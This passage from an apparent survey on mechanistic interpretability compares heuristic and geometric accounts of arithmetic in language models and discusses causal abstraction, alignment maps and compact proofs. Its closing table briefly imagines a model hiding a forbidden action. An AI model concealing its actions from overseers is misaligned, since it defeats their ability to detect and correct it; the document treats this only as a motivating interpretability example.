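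Equivalence can be tested by comparing two networks, without writing the descriptions down. The test involves making variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then checking whether each variant's internal vectors resemble its original's more than the other network's. The two networks score 1 if, for both networks, variants resemble their own original more no more than half the time, and 0 if they always do.

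They tested this on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list, and two count. With 100 networks per procedure, networks with the same procedure scored high with each other. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the counting ones. Equivalence seems to come in degrees, and two procedures can differ in detail while sharing a strategy. The method compares vectors only through linear maps, so it may miss similarities between strongly curved representations. It also relies on researchers correctly identifying the parts that do not matter.

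The heuristic and geometric accounts are not equivalent in this sense. A network that adds using rules whose outputs do not form circles would fit only the heuristic account. A network could also compute positions on a circle using neurons that each mix too many waves to follow a nameable rule, and it would fit only the geometric account. Both accounts can still be true of Llama or GPT-J, just as a tile can be both red and square, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

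### A test for "both are true at different levels"

If the coarser description is correct, it should follow from the finer one. Anyone who proposes the coarser description should be able to derive it from the network's parts and state the derivation's assumptions and errors.

He and colleagues do this for their network. Each neuron's output is a fixed wave over the possible answers, so a neuron always votes for the same answers, and only the strength of its vote depends on the input. For the sum of $x$ and $y$, the vote of neuron $m$ for answer $j$ is proportional to

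$$\cos^2\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\,\Big[\cos\omega(x+y-j)+2\cos(\omega j+2\phi_m)+\cos\big(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi_m\big)\Big]$$

where $\omega$ sets the neuron's frequency and $\phi_m$ is its phase, which says where its wave starts. Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the phase, and they cancel when the phases of many neurons are spread evenly around the circle. What is left, for each frequency, is

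$$\tfrac12\cos\omega(x+y-j)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2x-j)+\tfrac14\cos\omega(2y-j)$$

Added up over all frequencies, each of these cosines produces a peak at a single answer. For 18 + 4 modulo 23, the logits are proportional to these values:

| Answer | Value |
|---|---|
| 22, the right answer | 10.5 |
| 13, which is 18 + 18 modulo 23 | 4.75 |
| 8, which is 4 + 4 | 4.75 |
| any other | −1 |

The coarse description, "the network picks out the sum", follows from the contributions of single neurons. The derivation assumes that every frequency has the same number of neurons, that the neurons are equally strong, and that their phases are balanced. He and colleagues found all three to be approximately true in the trained network. The derivation also yields the error, two false peaks at twice each number, which the coarse description gives no reason to expect. They derived this for neurons that square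 their input, although the trained network's neurons cut off at zero. For neurons that cut off at zero, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

The original account of the Clock did not meet this standard. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues gave a readable algorithm but did not explain how the MLP computes logits of the form the algorithm requires. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J has a gap at the same step.

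Feucht and colleagues give a partial account for Llama-3.1-8B. They showed how the outputs of the 28 neurons they studied combine into roughly the right positions, and measured how much is lost by ignoring the rest of the layer. For ordinary addition, it is still unclear how earlier layers produce the inputs those neurons need.

One could run the same test on the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied in Llama3-8B. For each prompt, one would multiply every neuron's output vector by its activation, add up the results, and read off the position on each circle. If the positions match the sum the prompt asks for, the geometric account follows from the neurons, with a measurable error. If the model answers correctly but the positions are wrong, it is adding with rules that form no circle, and describing it at a different level would not make the geometric account true.

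## Why a mapping can be found from almost any network to any algorithm

Every test of whether a network implements an algorithm relies on an alignment map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and researchers choose the map. If they may choose any map, they can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. It would then mean little that both accounts of addition pass, because an account that nobody believes could pass too.

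### The rock that adds

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone looked for algorithms in neural networks. According to an early view, a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its states, in order, to the computation's states. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is too weak. Suppose a program reads 18, then reads 4, then outputs 22. A rock warming in the sun also passes through three states, at noon, at one o'clock and at two. If we label them "reads 18", "reads 4" and "outputs 22", then by this definition the rock has added 18 and 4.

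David Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter definition, which Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise. He treats the state of a computation as having several parts, and a physical system implements the computation only if it divides into matching parts that affect one another in the same way. The rock fails because no part of it plays the role of the 4, so there is nothing to change to a 5 to get 23.

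Causal abstraction makes much the same demand in more precise terms, but Geiger, Harding and Icard think it does not solve the problem. They read the theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* as an even stronger version of the old argument, because the theorem applies to causal abstraction itself.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the alignment map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations. "Abstraction" here means that the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

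1. One can list the possible inputs one by one. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer still contains the whole input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to set aside one coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
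5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Most of these assumptions are easy for a language model to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice models seem able to produce all of their tokens. The fifth is false of GPT-J in general, but it holds on the prompts that the model answers correctly, which are usually the only ones researchers test.

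Suppose a model adds correctly, and the algorithm is column addition with a variable for the carry. The proof builds the map in two stages.

The first stage deals with activations that occur when the model runs normally. The map encodes each one so that every coordinate identifies the whole prompt. This is possible because the prompts can be listed and a coordinate can be any real number, so each prompt can be assigned a different number. For the prompt "18 + 4", the coordinate set aside for the carry encodes the whole prompt, from which one can work out that the carry is 1.

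The second stage deals with swaps. Suppose we copy the carry coordinate from "11 + 4 =" into a run on "18 + 4 =". Column addition without the carry would answer 12. This mixture of one coordinate from "11 + 4" and the others from "18 + 4" never occurs in a normal run, so the first stage did not assign it any activations. The map can send it to any unused activations, and we choose some that make the model answer "12". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many of them, so some are always unused.

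Very little of this result comes from the model. The map detected the mixture and supplied activations for the answer that column addition would give. It could do the same for an algorithm that multiplies both numbers by 7, adds the products and divides the total by 7.

Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. Constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the network, and the theorem does not show that the map could be learned from a limited number of examples. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the problem arises in practice.

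### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest uses the neurons as they are, and the next rotates the activations, as distributed alignment search normally does. The most powerful is a small neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output.

They first returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. With rotations as the maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons scored much lower in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones. With the most powerful maps, it scored close to 100% in every layer. Someone who used only rotations might have concluded that the network no longer stores the comparisons separately by the third layer, but that conclusion depends on the choice of map.

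They then tried a network with random weights, which had never learned the task. The most powerful map still reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained network breaks the fifth assumption. The result is possible because IIA measures only what happens after a swap. Without a swap, translating the activations and then translating them back leaves them unchanged, so the network's answers are as bad as before. After a swap, the map can translate the altered activations back into ones that produce the right answer.

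The results for language models were more extreme. In *indirect object identification*, a model must complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With the powerful maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size. It also aligned with the two smallest models after training, although they never learn the task.

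The largest model began to get the answers right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers reached a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after that point. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would hope from a test of what a model has learned, and came close to perfect only once training had finished. But a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the rotation may have learned part of the task too.

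The danger is real, but although a map may exist for any algorithm, researchers can find only some of these maps in practice, even when they allow powerful ones. An algorithm that stores only the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too small. The maps for indirect object identification also failed on names outside their training examples.

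### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Simple maps do not guarantee a single answer either. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1. The researchers wanted to know which steps the network uses and where, and the network is small enough that they could try nearly all the possibilities.

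They went about it in two ways:

| | Looking for circuits first | Looking for algorithms first |
|---|---|---|
| What they tried | every part of the network that might work alone | two of the 56 formulas for XOR they could list |
| What counted as a success | the part computes XOR without the rest | an IIA of 100% |
| What they found | 85 circuits, with 535.8 possible readings each on average | 159 ways to place the formulas in the network, some for each formula |

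A reading assigns a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", to each neuron in the circuit. The 85 circuits have 45,543 readings in all.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more logical functions at once, up to about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

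The figure of 45,543 overstates the problem. Those readings only had to fit the activations in a circuit that works alone, whereas the 159 placements also had to predict the results of swaps. Two explanations also count as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, though a network may carry out a step twice. And two exact descriptions must still agree on the answer after any intervention that both cover. The problem is still serious, because two different formulas both passed the stricter test perfectly in one network.

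### Two paths to the same answer

Redundancy is one source of this ambiguity. A very small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how to deal with it. The paper is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

A network has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, $A$ and $B$, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

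$$A=X,\qquad B=X,\qquad Y=A\ \text{or}\ B$$

Suppose we test a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to 0. The output still equals $X$ whether we keep only $A$, only $B$, or both, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful by this test. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Because the two neurons are exact copies, no reasonable preference can break the tie.

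To tell the circuits apart, we have to change one neuron and leave the other alone. A circuit that leaves a neuron out predicts that changing it has no effect:

| $X$ | Change | Network's output | Predicted by $A$ alone | Predicted by $B$ alone | Predicted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 0 | set $B$ to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
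| 1 | set $A$ to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons gets every row right. Changing $A$ in both directions is enough to show this, since setting it to 1 rules out the circuit with $B$ alone and setting it to 0 rules out the circuit with $A$ alone. These changes are interchange interventions, because $A$ takes the values 1 and 0 on real inputs.

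More tests can only shorten the list of descriptions that fit exactly. In this example we knew which tests to add, but in a large network a second path may be active only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. Until someone finds those interventions, researchers should report every description that fits.

### How far to restrict the maps

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The proof needs a map that can send each combination of activations to any chosen point, and a rotation cannot do that. Another reason to prefer linear maps is that a neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

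It is hard to say why the line should fall exactly there. Some networks store information in a nonlinear form, which a linear map will miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each symbol a direction and each place in the sequence a different magnitude. They know of no pretrained large language model that has been shown to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, list the number helix as evidence for such encodings.

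For the helix, this disagreement depends largely on which variable one means. The sine and cosine of a number's position on a circle are linear in the activations, so a linear map can read them. A fixed formula that needs no training can calculate the last digit from those two values, although the digit is not a linear function of them.

Researchers cannot settle how networks store information with tests that assume an answer. If we allow only linear maps, we will miss any non-linear encoding, but allowing every map lets us find whatever we look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They think their language-model results favour linear maps, but admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. The same dispute arose earlier over probes and was never settled.

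Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that one rule for which maps to allow will suit every system and task. They also point out that even a contrived map gives perfect control over the network, so excluding it requires a criterion other than control. One possible criterion is whether the description still holds on new inputs.

Allowing only linear maps is not strict enough in any case. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show this with two-digit addition in Llama3.1-8B. They looked for a variable that records whether the sum needs a carry. If the model has one, copying it from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", which needs no carry, into "The sum of 27 and 64 is" should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not reliably find such a variable with rotations alone, but they could with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

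The extra freedom matters because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction, whereas a general linear map does not. Suppose one direction $u$ differs between prompts with and without a carry, and another direction $w$, at right angles to it, shifts the answer by tens. The model itself need not connect them. Now use the new coordinates

$$z_1=u,\qquad z_2=w-ku$$

and swap only $z_1$. Since $w=z_2+kz_1$, a change of $\Delta u$ in the first direction also changes $w$ by $k\,\Delta u$. For example, let $u$ be 1 with a carry and −1 without, and suppose that $w$ has to fall by 8 to lower the answer by ten. With $k=4$, the swap does exactly that. A rotation that swaps one coordinate could lower $w$ by at most 1 if the two prompts start with the same $w$.

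Two results suggest that the carry variable in Llama is an artefact of this kind. In a plot of the two coordinates, one direction separated the prompts and another, at right angles to it, changed the answer. Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The drop may be real, since removing two random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%, but it is small. The two results are strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of the model may have made up for the loss.

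They could also make the carry direction shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do. In a small Pythia model, they found a "variable" that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman.

An alternative to fixing the class of maps in advance is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. This measures how much the method finds when there is nothing to find. In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT better than chance, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. This comparison would expose the untrained-network results above. It might not expose the false carry variable, which depends on directions that exist in a trained model.

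### What this means for the two accounts of addition

Both accounts use maps far simpler than those in the theorem. The heuristic account uses each neuron's activity directly, checking whether it fits a rule. The geometric account uses weighted sums to read nine fixed functions of a number, eight of them periodic. Neither map is flexible enough to produce suitable activations for every swap.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found their map by fitting a helix, which they did not adjust to produce the right answers. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no meaningful effect. The theorem is therefore no reason to dismiss either account as trivial.

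Feucht and colleagues searched for the 16 directions that encode the sum in Llama-3.1-8B by checking which swaps change the answer. This later evidence needs more care because such a search can connect unrelated directions. But silencing the 28 neurons that write most strongly to the subspace spanned by these directions lowered the model's addition accuracy by about 70 points, whereas removing the false carry variable lowered it by 0.3 points.

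Finding a simple mapping for either the clean algorithm or the heuristics does not rule out other accounts of the network. The XOR experiments used only single neurons and small groups of neurons, without rotating the activations, and still found several algorithms in one network.

The heuristic account could have the same ambiguity as the two-path example, because Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules mainly by switching neurons off. They showed that a small set of neurons is enough, but they didn't rule out that another set would be too. The equivalent of setting $A$ to 1 would be to switch on the neurons for "the sum ends in 3" during "18 + 4 =" and check whether the score for "23" rises as much as expected from those neurons' output vectors.

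The geometric account competes with other algorithms that could use the same circles. A model could combine the circles by the Clock's multiplication or by the Pizza's midpoints, or it could use the circles with short periods as the units digit in column addition. Patching in a whole helix does not distinguish these algorithms, since each would give the right sum. Researchers would have to swap or remove only some of the circles to tell them apart.

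## What makes one faithful description more correct than another

If both accounts of addition passed the missing tests, people could still disagree about whether one of them is the correct description of the network, because they disagree about what makes a description correct.

### One right description or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network has exactly one correct explanation, which other descriptions only approximate. They call it the *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of how the network gets from input to output using the structures it has learned. A description is faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there, so giving the same answers is not enough. This standard is hard to apply to the two accounts of addition, because each matches part of the activations and the definition does not settle whether rules that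 switch on and off or positions on circles match more closely.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that several descriptions can be right at once. Its subject is whether beliefs are real, but its main example is a printed image of 900 dots that shows five black bars, blurred by random errors. Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are too many errors. Dennett proposes that a pattern in data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than listing every data point.

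Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's story, Jones predicts the next dot from a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a pattern in Jones's errors, so he predicts better but must calculate much more. If they bet on the next dot, both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong. Which pattern to use depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation is practical.

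The right amount of detail also depends on which effect is being explained, as an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows. In his 1992 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. It would have pecked at crimson too, so it is better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red than because it was scarlet. A good cause includes what made a difference to the effect and leaves out what did not. If we ask why Llama answered "22", it may not matter which of several neurons for even sums were active, but it does matter if we ask why removing one particular neuron changed the answer to "21".

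### Implementation is cheap, explanation is not

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that the value of an explanation depends on its purpose. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's view that explaining something means knowing what would have made a difference to it and being able, at least in principle, to control it. Even a contrived alignment map provides such control, so they require more of an explanation than of an implementation.

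If we cared only about one fixed system and a fixed list of inputs, they think control would be almost all we could ask for. But we usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to know how it will handle new inputs or behave after further training. We also often cannot say exactly what belongs to the task.

An algorithm explains more when the system can handle new kinds of input with the same steps. For example, a child might be able to tell whether two pairs are alike when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also manage with arrows that point up or down. If they fail, the internal state we had labelled "same" meant at most "same expression".

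On this view, an explanation is good if it predicts well enough for our purpose, so which description is better may depend on the purpose. Whether a network implements an algorithm is still a matter of fact, but implementation is too easy to establish to show which description is better.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that people sometimes have reason to prefer a less accurate description. When GPT-J answers "12" to "18 + 4 =", the answer is clearly wrong. Saying that GPT-J has an internal state that stands for the sum, and that this state is mistaken, is a further claim. An exact description would include the state taking the value 12 on this prompt, so it would not count that value as a mistake. Only an idealised algorithm, which describes GPT-J less accurately, specifies that the value should have been 22.

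Kantamneni and Tegmark rely on such an idealisation when they suspect that GPT-J executes the Clock algorithm badly. The idealisation might be justified because simple algorithms tend to predict better in general, or because a larger system may treat the output as an error and correct it. Nothing corrects GPT-J when it answers in a single pass, so only better prediction could justify describing it with the Clock algorithm.

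### Interventions that a wrong description survives

Researchers usually prefer the description that stays accurate under the wider range of interventions. A dispute closely resembling the one about addition, but concerning another kind of arithmetic, shows the weakness of this criterion.

A small network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that results from combining them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks turn each reordering into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded instead that each neuron follows a rule about cosets, which here are sets such as "all reorderings that move object 1 to place 3". In their account, a neuron is inactive if the result belongs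 to its set, and otherwise it favours answers outside the set.

Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with a series of interventions, and the results were consistent with it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same interventions in a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and found effects in the same direction. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. Passing an intervention test supports a description only if rival descriptions would have failed the same test.

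### Predicting what the network does with new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known algorithm helps to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks for which other researchers had already proposed at least a partial algorithm. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. Their best method works as follows:

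1. They find the directions that encode one of the algorithm's variables, using prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. They run the model on a new prompt and copy the values in those directions into several of the old prompts.
3. They count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The more often it does, the more likely they think it is that the model answered the new prompt correctly.

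The new prompts differed from the old ones in ways that should not matter, such as the currency format or the language the names came from. Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a correctly answered prompt above a wrongly answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the currency format changed, their method scored 0.856, while the model's own confidence in its answer scored at most 0.631. In a task about who received an object, with names from another language, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767. Their method was best in 8 of 10 such tests and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

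This is good evidence that a correct algorithm can predict more than the cases used to find it. Predictions generally improved as IIA rose, until IIA came close to 100%. Some directions in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes those variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. When two candidate descriptions have a similar IIA, they suggest choosing the one that predicts better.

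Prediction cannot be the only criterion, though. On familiar inputs, the model's confidence often predicted correctness almost as well as the method did, and on multiple-choice questions slightly better, even though a confidence score describes no mechanism. The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, so it could not predict that GPT-J will answer "12".

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the formula that best predicted a network's output was wrong about its main mechanism. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied small networks that add with the Pizza algorithm. Yet in their main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits, against 86% for the Pizza formula. The neurons also carry weaker waves at twice their main frequency, which help where the Pizza algorithm performs poorly. When the researchers isolated the part of the neurons' output that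 contributes most to the computation, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 85%.

### How to measure economy

Dennett's criterion lets us put a number on economy. GPT-J answers about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 incorrectly. For simplicity, suppose that all its answers are numbers from 0 to 198. Each answer then takes $\log_2 199\approx 7.6$ bits to write down:

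| Description of GPT-J's answers | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| every answer, one by one | 76,000 bits |
| "the correct sum", plus a list of exceptions | 22,000 bits |
| the same, with shorter codes for answers that are off by 10 | 14,000 bits |

In the second row, marking which answers are wrong takes about 7,100 bits, and specifying each wrong answer takes another 7.6 bits. In the third row, the 7.6 bits fall to 3.5 because about three quarters of GPT-J's numerical mistakes are off by exactly 10. Like Brown, we have found a pattern in the errors, and it is worth including because stating it takes far fewer bits than the 8,000 it saves.

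This measures only a description of behaviour. A description of the network's internals also needs an alignment map, and a short algorithm with an enormous map is not a short description overall. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system has a pattern in the fullest sense if a short program can interpret the system as having it. This criterion would count against maps that fit any algorithm to any network, without requiring every map to be linear.

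The main objection to economy is that it has no single measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish between the number of things an explanation mentions, its length, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank the same two explanations differently. Economy also has to be weighed against completeness, since the shortest description may leave out nearly everything. Completeness alone is no better a criterion, because only the network itself is a fully complete description of the network.

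### Scoring an explanation by the proof it makes possible

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) gives a way to measure economy and completeness together. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation. Wherever their explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, which weakens the guarantee.

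They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers do this with one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number below it and copies the number it attends to most. There are 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers wrote proofs that use different amounts of this explanation:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
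|---|---|---|
| run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| treat the paths through the network separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| also use how the attention head works | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less work than the second, but its guarantee drops much further because the explanation is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues found that proofs treating attention as depending on a single direction tended to give stronger guarantees in networks where this was closer to the truth. An explanation can therefore be judged by the length of its proof, which measures economy, and by the strength of the guarantee, which measures how well the explanation fits.

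Wu and colleagues used this method on the networks that combine reorderings. They noticed that the matrices in the first account shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For the most common kind of matrix, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. From this they derived an explanation that includes both earlier observations. One set of a neuron's input weights fits the new explanation exactly when it fits both the matrix account and the coset account. Each earlier group had described single neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine.

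They then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 trained networks. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every one. Proofs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in a third of the time it takes to check every input. For most of the others, these proofs guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that many of those networks did not fit the explanation. All 100 had fit the looser descriptions in the earlier papers, so the failed proofs revealed a gap that nobody had noticed.

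However, a weak guarantee does not refute an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic about the coset account.

Yip and colleagues applied the approach to the MLP in the Pizza networks. They treat each neuron as one thin rectangle under a curve, so that adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

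$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(\tfrac{\theta}{2}+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta-\gamma)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the sum, $\gamma$ the angle of a possible answer, and $\phi$ a phase that differs from neuron to neuron. The right-hand side is largest when the answer equals the sum. Because the curve's slope is bounded, we can use the widths of the rectangles to bound the total error without checking every sum. For the main network, this proves that the relative error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error is only 3% to 5%.

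That difference becomes a serious problem in larger networks, because worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to produce such proofs automatically, using a dictionary of features that covers all layers at once. Each proof treats a neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the rest as error. In one layer of a language model with 33 million parameters, keeping only the strongest feature preserved about 10% of the performance that the full dictionary recovered. Training the dictionary differently raised this to 63%. The method still gives useful guarantees only for single MLP layers, not for a whole model, so a compact proof that GPT-J can add is a long way off.

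### Explanations that could fit anything

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take several *explanatory virtues* into account. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which the two collected from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The most important ones for choosing between explanations, in their view, are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation accounts for data that nobody had when they proposed it. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers

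$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. In other words, nobody can improve the explanation by adding an exception or removing a part.

Wu and colleagues' explanation was modestly fruitful because it helps with an earlier puzzle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, even though the two are the same size. In the new explanation, the more common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

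Broad claims about heuristics tend to be particularly easy to vary. In 2024, a researcher proposed on an online forum that interpretability should make heuristics, rather than features, its basic object of study. The researcher defined a heuristic as a simple, understandable function that a model has learned from its training data. On this view, everything a network does comes from layers of heuristics, each using the results of earlier ones. The researcher accepted that one answer may have many good explanations, provided each is faithful, complete, minimal and understandable.

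One reader replied that this claim cannot be wrong, since a large enough collection of simple functions can describe any computation. The description also wouldn't have to be understandable, just as a computer isn't easy to understand even though each of its logic gates is. The reader suggested adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones. The researcher agreed that some versions of the claim are unfalsifiable, but wanted more evidence before choosing limits.

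Another reader mentioned experiments in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It did well with a shift of 13, which is common in online text, but it also did better with short shifts than with long ones. The reader took this as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. The researcher answered that a chain of heuristics, each moving a letter by one place, would produce the same result. That may be true, but most people would call such a chain an algorithm, and if it also counts as heuristics, then describing a network as heuristics no longer rules anything out.

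Nikankin and colleagues' account of addition is easier to test because it lists the kinds of rule, identifies the neurons, and describes them as combining in no particular order.

### How the two accounts of addition score

The evidence from interventions is somewhat stronger for the geometric account, because researchers have set its quantities to chosen values and not just switched parts of the network off. Neither group of researchers used interventions that would have ruled out a rival algorithm.

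The geometric account also does better on new inputs. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers worked for the rest, and Llama uses the same sums to answer questions about months. But no one has tested whether the helix explains how GPT-J adds numbers above 99. Nikankin and colleagues labelled their neurons using every pair of numbers from 0 to 300, so no sums in that range were left to test the labels on. The best evidence that the labels generalise is that many neurons kept the same types of rule in word problems and Python code. Huang and colleagues' method could test both accounts by copying the circle positions, or the states of the rule-like neurons, from a new sum into familiar ones and seeing which better predicts whether the model gets the new sum right.

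Which description is simpler depends on what we count. The helix uses nine functions of a number, which are much simpler than 3,200 neurons with rules. But we must also specify a direction for each function, and nine directions with 4,096 entries each make about 37,000 numbers per layer. For each rule, we need only a name and the position of its neuron. If we take the network as given, both maps are short, because a simple program can fit the helix or label the neurons.

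The heuristic account covers more of what the models do, since it includes larger numbers and all four operations, but it leaves out how the rules fit together, as the coset account did. The geometric account lacks the step that combines two angles into one. A proof based on either account would have to assume the worst case for the missing part, so it currently wouldn't guarantee much.

An experiment could separate the two descriptions more directly. For the prompt "18 + 4 =", researchers could take neurons with a period of 10, switch off those for sums that end in 2, and switch on those for sums that end in 1 and in 3, equally strongly. If each neuron only favours the answers that fit its rule, the model should then prefer numbers such as 21 and 23. If the neurons form a circle, the outputs of the active ones point to 36 and 108 degrees and combine to point to 72 degrees, the position of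 2, so the model should still answer "22".

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to try this. Their six periods give 11 coordinates, two for each circle and one for period 2. With 28 activations, there must be at least 17 independent ways to change them without moving any position. Researchers could compare these changes with equally large ones that move the positions, using new sums and keeping activations within the normal range.

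If only changes in position affect the answer, it does not matter which neurons produced the position, just as the exact shade of red did not matter to the pigeon. The geometric account would then better explain the answer at that layer. If both kinds of change affect the answer equally, the positions leave out something that the neurons carry, and an adequate description would have to include it.

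## Which description is more useful for safety

People who work on AI safety want to use descriptions of a network for four tasks, and the description that is better for one task is not always better for another.

| Task | Example in addition | Example in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failures | Which sums will GPT-J get wrong? | When will a model behave badly? |
| Locating a fault | Which step failed when it answered "12" to "18 + 4 ="? | Why did a model hide a forbidden action? |
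| Changing behaviour | Can we repair that step and leave the rest alone? | Can we remove a harmful tendency but keep the model's skills? |
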